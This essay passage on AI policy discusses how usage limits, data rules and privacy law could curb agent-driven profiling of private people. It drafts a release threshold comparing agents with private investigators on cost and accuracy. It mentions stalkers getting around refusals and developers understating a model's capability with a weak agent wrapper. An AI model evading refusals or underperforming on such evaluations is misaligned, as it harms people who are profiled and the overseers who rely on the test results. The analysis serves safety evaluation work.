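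Providers could also set limits on how people use a model instead of how capable it is. Anthropic's table already has the heading "Capability or usage threshold". A provider could let an ordinary account research ten private people a day and ask for a verified purpose beyond that. The city police with 20,000 protesters would then need 2,000 account-days, or 200 accounts for ten days, which the provider would have a good chance of noticing. The limit would hardly affect most journalists and recruiters, but it would also hardly affect a stalker, who has one target, and a government could avoid it by running an open model. It mainly addresses mass profiling by people with moderate resources.

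Rules about data work against every model, including open ones. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans systems that build face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Since August 2026, data brokers in California have had to process deletion requests that residents make through a single state website, though these requests don't cover information from public records. Posts are harder to protect. Lermen and colleagues note that for structured data such as film ratings, earlier researchers found that the only generally effective protection was not to release the data. They think free text needs similar reconsideration, but acknowledge that it is what makes online communities valuable.

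Privacy law can apply directly to the person or company that compiles a dossier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal information even when it is already public, so a company that builds files on people needs a legal basis and normally has to inform them. But the regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, so someone who privately compiles a file on a former partner may fall outside it until they publish the file or share it widely. Stalking laws may apply, but usually only once there is a pattern of behaviour.

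Paleka and colleagues point to the mosaic theory, under which US courts have treated long-term collection of someone's movements as a Fourth Amendment search, even though anyone could have observed each movement. The amendment restricts governments, so it would not stop an employer or a stalker. It is also uncertain whether courts would extend the theory from tracking movements to a file that an agent compiles from old posts. 爱范儿 argues that the law should focus more on the large-scale automated collection and analysis of public information. Such a law could require police to get a warrant before profiling a crowd of protesters, which a developer's threshold cannot do.

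Of these measures, limits on use and rules for the police address mass profiling, while data rules do more to protect a woman whose former partner is looking for her address. None of them shows how good the next model will be at identifying and profiling people, so published tests would be useful alongside any of them. A threshold would mainly add a commitment that the developer makes before it knows the score and has a finished model it wants to sell.

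### A draft threshold

A developer that wanted to make such a commitment could adapt Paleka and colleagues' comparison with private investigators. A hypothetical version might read:

> Before each major release, we will run the model as an agent with web search and ask it intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, using a version that does not refuse. The model reaches the threshold if it answers as many questions correctly as professional investigators working online, at no more than a tenth of their cost. We will then limit how many private people one account can research, monitor for attempts to locate or unmask individuals, and publish the results. We will not release the model until these safeguards work.

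The ability in this draft is answering personal questions about a named person. The test removes refusals because a stalker may find a way around them, and the safeguards should match what the model could do in that case.

Paleka and colleagues' investigators answered 55% of the questions for an average of $284, so a tenth of their cost is $28.40. The agent reached 55% for $16, about 6% of the investigators' cost, which is well within this threshold. Its better result, 78% for $70, would not have met the threshold by itself because $70 is about a quarter of the investigators' cost. A rule based on low cost can miss a model that is expensive but finds much more, so a developer might want a second rule for that case.

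The crossing is less certain than the prices suggest. If the investigators had needed only two and a quarter hours for each person instead of four, their bill would have been about $160 and the agent would have been right at the limit. The scores also come from 88 questions about seven people. Treating the answers as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scores of 55% is:

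1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 88) ≈ 0.15

The agent could therefore be up to 15 points better or worse than the investigators. To reduce the margin to five points, a developer would need about 760 questions, which means 60 volunteers with the same dozen or so questions each. The investigators' fees would be about $17,000. Because answers about the same person tend to be right or wrong together, the developer would actually need more than 60 volunteers.

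The draft has other gaps that a developer could exploit. Paleka and colleagues tested a complete agent, but a threshold applies to a model. A developer could build a weak agent around a capable model and get a low score that understates what the model can do. Outside testers could check for this by building their own agent around the same model and comparing the results.

The comparison with people would also change over time. Investigators in the study could use AI services, and as these improve, investigators will work faster and charge less per case. A model that costs an eighteenth as much as an investigator today might cost a fifth as much in a few years while being no less dangerous. The developer could avoid this by fixing the comparison at a stated year, as OpenAI and Anthropic do elsewhere, and adjusting only for inflation.

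The draft also does not distinguish false answers from blanks. Adding a limit on false claims to the threshold would make sense if the main fear were a stalker getting an accurate dossier, but it would be a mistake if the fear were wrongful accusations, because an agent that made many false claims would then escape the safeguards. It would be better to publish the error rate next to the score and leave it out of the threshold.

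Since an agent has already reached the drafted level, a second level should mark the next serious change. It could be set where an agent matches the investigators at a hundredth of their cost, or $2.84 per person. Chen and colleagues' agent already costs less than $3 per person, but it mostly gathered professional facts and online accounts, so its results don't show that it could answer 55% of Paleka and colleagues' more intrusive questions. If the cost of the same performance halved every year, an agent that costs $16 per person now would reach $2.84 in about two and a half years.

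A threshold based on the hardest cases would better measure the danger to individuals. The developer could recruit volunteers who have recently moved and tried to keep their new address off the internet, give the agent what a former partner would know, and count how often it finds the address. The threshold might be finding one address in ten. No published result shows whether current agents reach that rate.
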